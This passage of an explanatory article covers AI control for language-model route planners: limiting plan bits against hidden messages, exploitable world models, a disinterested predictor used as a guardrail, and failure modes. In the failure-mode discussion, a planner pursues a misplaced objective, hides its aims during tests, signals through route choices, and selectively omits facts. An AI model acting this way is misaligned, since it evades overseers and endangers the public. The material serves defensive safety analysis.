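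Dalrymple would also limit the complexity of the plans that leave the secure system, so that they can't carry long hidden messages. A plan limited to 100 bits has room for at most 20 letters at five bits each. This makes it harder for a planner to send instructions to an accomplice, but it doesn't stop the planner from choosing Quarry Road over River Road, because that choice takes only one bit.

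### When the supplied model is wrong

Outside knowledge can also protect people from mistakes in the supplied model. Suppose the model gives a total distance of 10 by River Road and 11 by Quarry Road. In reality, River Road floods on one trip in ten, and the resulting detour adds 50, so its true average is 15. A planner confined to the supplied model would choose River Road, while one that knew about the floods could choose Quarry Road.

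Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, prove that mistakes of this kind are almost unavoidable in a broad class of planning problems. They compare the true rules of an environment, T, with a model of them, T′. A policy π has an expected total reward J_T(π) in reality and J_T′(π) according to the model, with later rewards counting for less. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

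J_T(π) > J_T(π′) but J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

Of the two policies, the one that scores strictly higher under the model scores strictly lower in reality. The flooded road is an example if reward is the negative of distance. A planner can choose the worse policy just by relying on the model, without any cunning.

The theorem holds for environments with finitely many states and actions, under these conditions:

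- Policies can vary, at least a little, in how likely they are to take each action in each state. In mathematical terms, the set of policies contains an open subset.
- Neither T nor T′ is trivial, meaning that neither gives every policy the same total reward.
- T and T′ don't rank all the policies in the same order.

Every such pair is exploitable. The last condition is weaker than this conclusion, since two rankings can differ merely because one has a tie where the other doesn't. The theorem shows that there must also be a strict reversal somewhere.

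The proof considers small changes to a policy. If one raises total reward in reality and lowers it in the model, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If no such change exists, the two expected totals, J_T and J_T′, always increase in the same direction. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the two policy rankings must then be identical, using the fact that total reward is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities.

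Reversals can occur even among policies that a sensible planner would consider. The theorem applies to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best, and to policies that almost always take the same action in a given state. It doesn't apply to a finite list of plans, such as two fixed routes to a clinic. Such a list may or may not contain a reversal, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no general condition that rules one out.

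The theorem proves only that a reversed pair exists. It doesn't show that a planner will choose the worse policy, or that the difference is large enough to matter. A second result, which covers finite lists as well, limits the size of the problem. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities for any action. Reversals in which both sides see a gap of more than ε are impossible as long as the planner's effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead it looks, is at most

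H = ( (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ) / 2

For ε = 1, an error of 1% gives a safe horizon of 11 steps. Cutting the error a hundredfold, to 0.01%, extends the horizon only to 101 steps. A model that omits a 10% chance of flooding has an error of at least 10%, which leaves a horizon of about four steps. Long plans therefore need extremely accurate models, whatever information the planner has.

Confinement prevents the planner from using outside knowledge to avoid these errors, as with the flood, or to seek them out, as with the inspections. A confined planner can still run into either problem by accident.

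Outside knowledge may also be out of date. If the council has raised River Road above the flood line, the planner that avoids it travels 11 instead of 10. If the road still floods, avoiding it saves 4 on average. The possible saving is four times the possible loss, so heeding the old reports is worthwhile if the chance that they are still true is more than 20%.

A firm could get some of this benefit without letting the planner leak by asking a separate language model what the file leaves out and having a person decide what to add. The supplied model would then state the flood explicitly, where an auditor could see it. The person might also learn about the lax inspections and write a rule about them. But this works only if the language model mentions both facts, and it could mention only the flood in order to keep Quarry Road attractive.

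### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design from the research organisation LawZero that would separate a predictor's knowledge from motive. The predictor may model people, deception and the consequences of its own answers, but it is meant to be *disinterested*, meaning that training gives it no preference about which outcomes its predictions bring about.

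The predictor estimates the probability that statements are true, given a fixed body of evidence. Before training, the developers mark most of their text as reports of what somebody said. For example, "River Road never floods" becomes "the council said that River Road never floods". The predictor then has to estimate the probability that the council was right, so training does less to make it imitate the council.

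Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. For example, developers may not keep the version whose deployed forecasts came true most often, because a predictor can make its forecasts come true by influencing events. Developers can use results they observe later only as ordinary evidence in a new training run.

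Bengio and colleagues use the same predictor as a guardrail. Before the system gives an answer or takes an action, the predictor estimates how much doing so would raise the probability of a specified harm. If the increase is too large, the system does not proceed. Lacking relevant information would make the system less safe here. For example, a guardrail with no information about lax inspections would underestimate the danger of sending hazardous cargo along Quarry Road.

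The safety argument rests on how rare dangerous predictors are. Training could in principle produce one that underestimates harm across many questions in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they score in training, and prove that

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favours some over others, and C limits how much training can increase that share. As an illustration, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The researchers argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards such coordination, but they don't measure either.

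The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or the safety of agents that other people build with the predictor. If a smuggler's program queried an honest predictor for the least inspected road, the predictor would give the right answer unless the guardrail stopped it. The argument concerns harms that require many errors of judgement or very large ones, while the Quarry Road plan needs only one small preference.

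A firm also can't assume that an existing language model is disinterested. Bengio and colleagues suspect that learning to imitate human text can give a model human drives, and that training on people's approval makes this worse. Their design isn't ready to replace such models, because they specify what the step that marks up the text must achieve but don't provide a finished method for it. If the design works, though, what the predictor knows will matter much less, and people can concentrate on the program that decides how to use its answers.

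### Honest mistakes, misplaced objectives and hidden aims

How much leakage a firm can tolerate depends on what could go wrong with its planner. The table compares a planner that only makes honest mistakes with two kinds that are more worrying.

| What the planner does | How much leakage is tolerable | Whether a verified plan is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to carry out the task but makes mistakes | A lot, if its knowledge is mostly correct | Yes, if the supplied model covers what matters |
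| Optimises for something the supplied model leaves out | Very little about facts that serve that objective | Only if the specification rules out the resulting harm |
| Pursues aims of its own | Almost none, including through timing and explanations | Only if the specification rules out the harm, including hidden messages |

If a planner's mistakes are accidental, confinement matters mostly because it makes the planner predictable. A validator will catch a plan to drive along a nonexistent road, but it won't catch a flood that the supplied model omits. In that case, the planner's outside knowledge is more likely to help than to hurt. A firm using the planner would gain more from improving the supplied model than from eliminating the last fraction of a bit of leakage.

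A planner can learn to optimise for the wrong thing without anyone intending it. Suppose the firm fine-tunes its planner on real deliveries and rewards early arrivals. Vans on Quarry Road avoid inspection and arrive sooner, so the planner learns to favour that route. The supplied model contains nothing about inspections, and every plan passes the validator. The reward for speed becomes a safety problem because the planner uses information about inspections from outside the supplied model.

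Confinement would reduce this harm but might not remove it. If 1,000 vans carry illegal cargo, the leaking planner sends all of them along Quarry Road, while a confined planner that chooses at random still sends about 500. A rule in the supplied model that sends every van past an inspection point would work better. Confinement is more valuable when a harm depends on many choices. If a harm requires ten independent choices between two options to all go a particular way, a confined planner that picks at random will cause it about once in 1,024 attempts, while a planner with the right knowledge could cause it every time.

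The matched-pair test works well for finding a misplaced objective, because the planner has no reason to hide it. A planner with aims of its own might behave perfectly in every test and use its pretrained knowledge only on the one delivery where it matters. Average leakage would then be a poor measure of the danger. Small leaks also add up. If a planner can choose freely between two roads on each of 1,000 deliveries, its choices could carry 1,000 bits, enough to send a 200-letter message to anyone who can watch the vans.

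Verifying plans against a single best-guess model of the world is also weaker here, because the planner may steer towards that model's errors. Verifying them against the worst case consistent with what the modellers know protects better but rejects more plans.

The firm can go further by returning only the canonical plan and keeping the earlier precautions against leaks through timing, missing answers and explanations. The planner's aims then can't influence what the customer receives. The canonical plan may still send a van into a flood or past a lax inspection, but only where a classical planner following the same rule would too. This protection disappears if the same language model also writes the supplied model.
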